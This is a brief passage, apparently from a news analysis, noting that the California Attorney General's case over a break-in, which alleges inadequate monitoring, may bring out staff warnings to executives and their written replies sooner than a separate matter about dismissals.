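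The California Attorney General's case over the break-in may produce evidence sooner. The case does not concern the dismissals, but it includes an accusation of inadequate monitoring, so the state's lawyers have good reason to ask for staff's warnings to executives before July and the executives' written replies.
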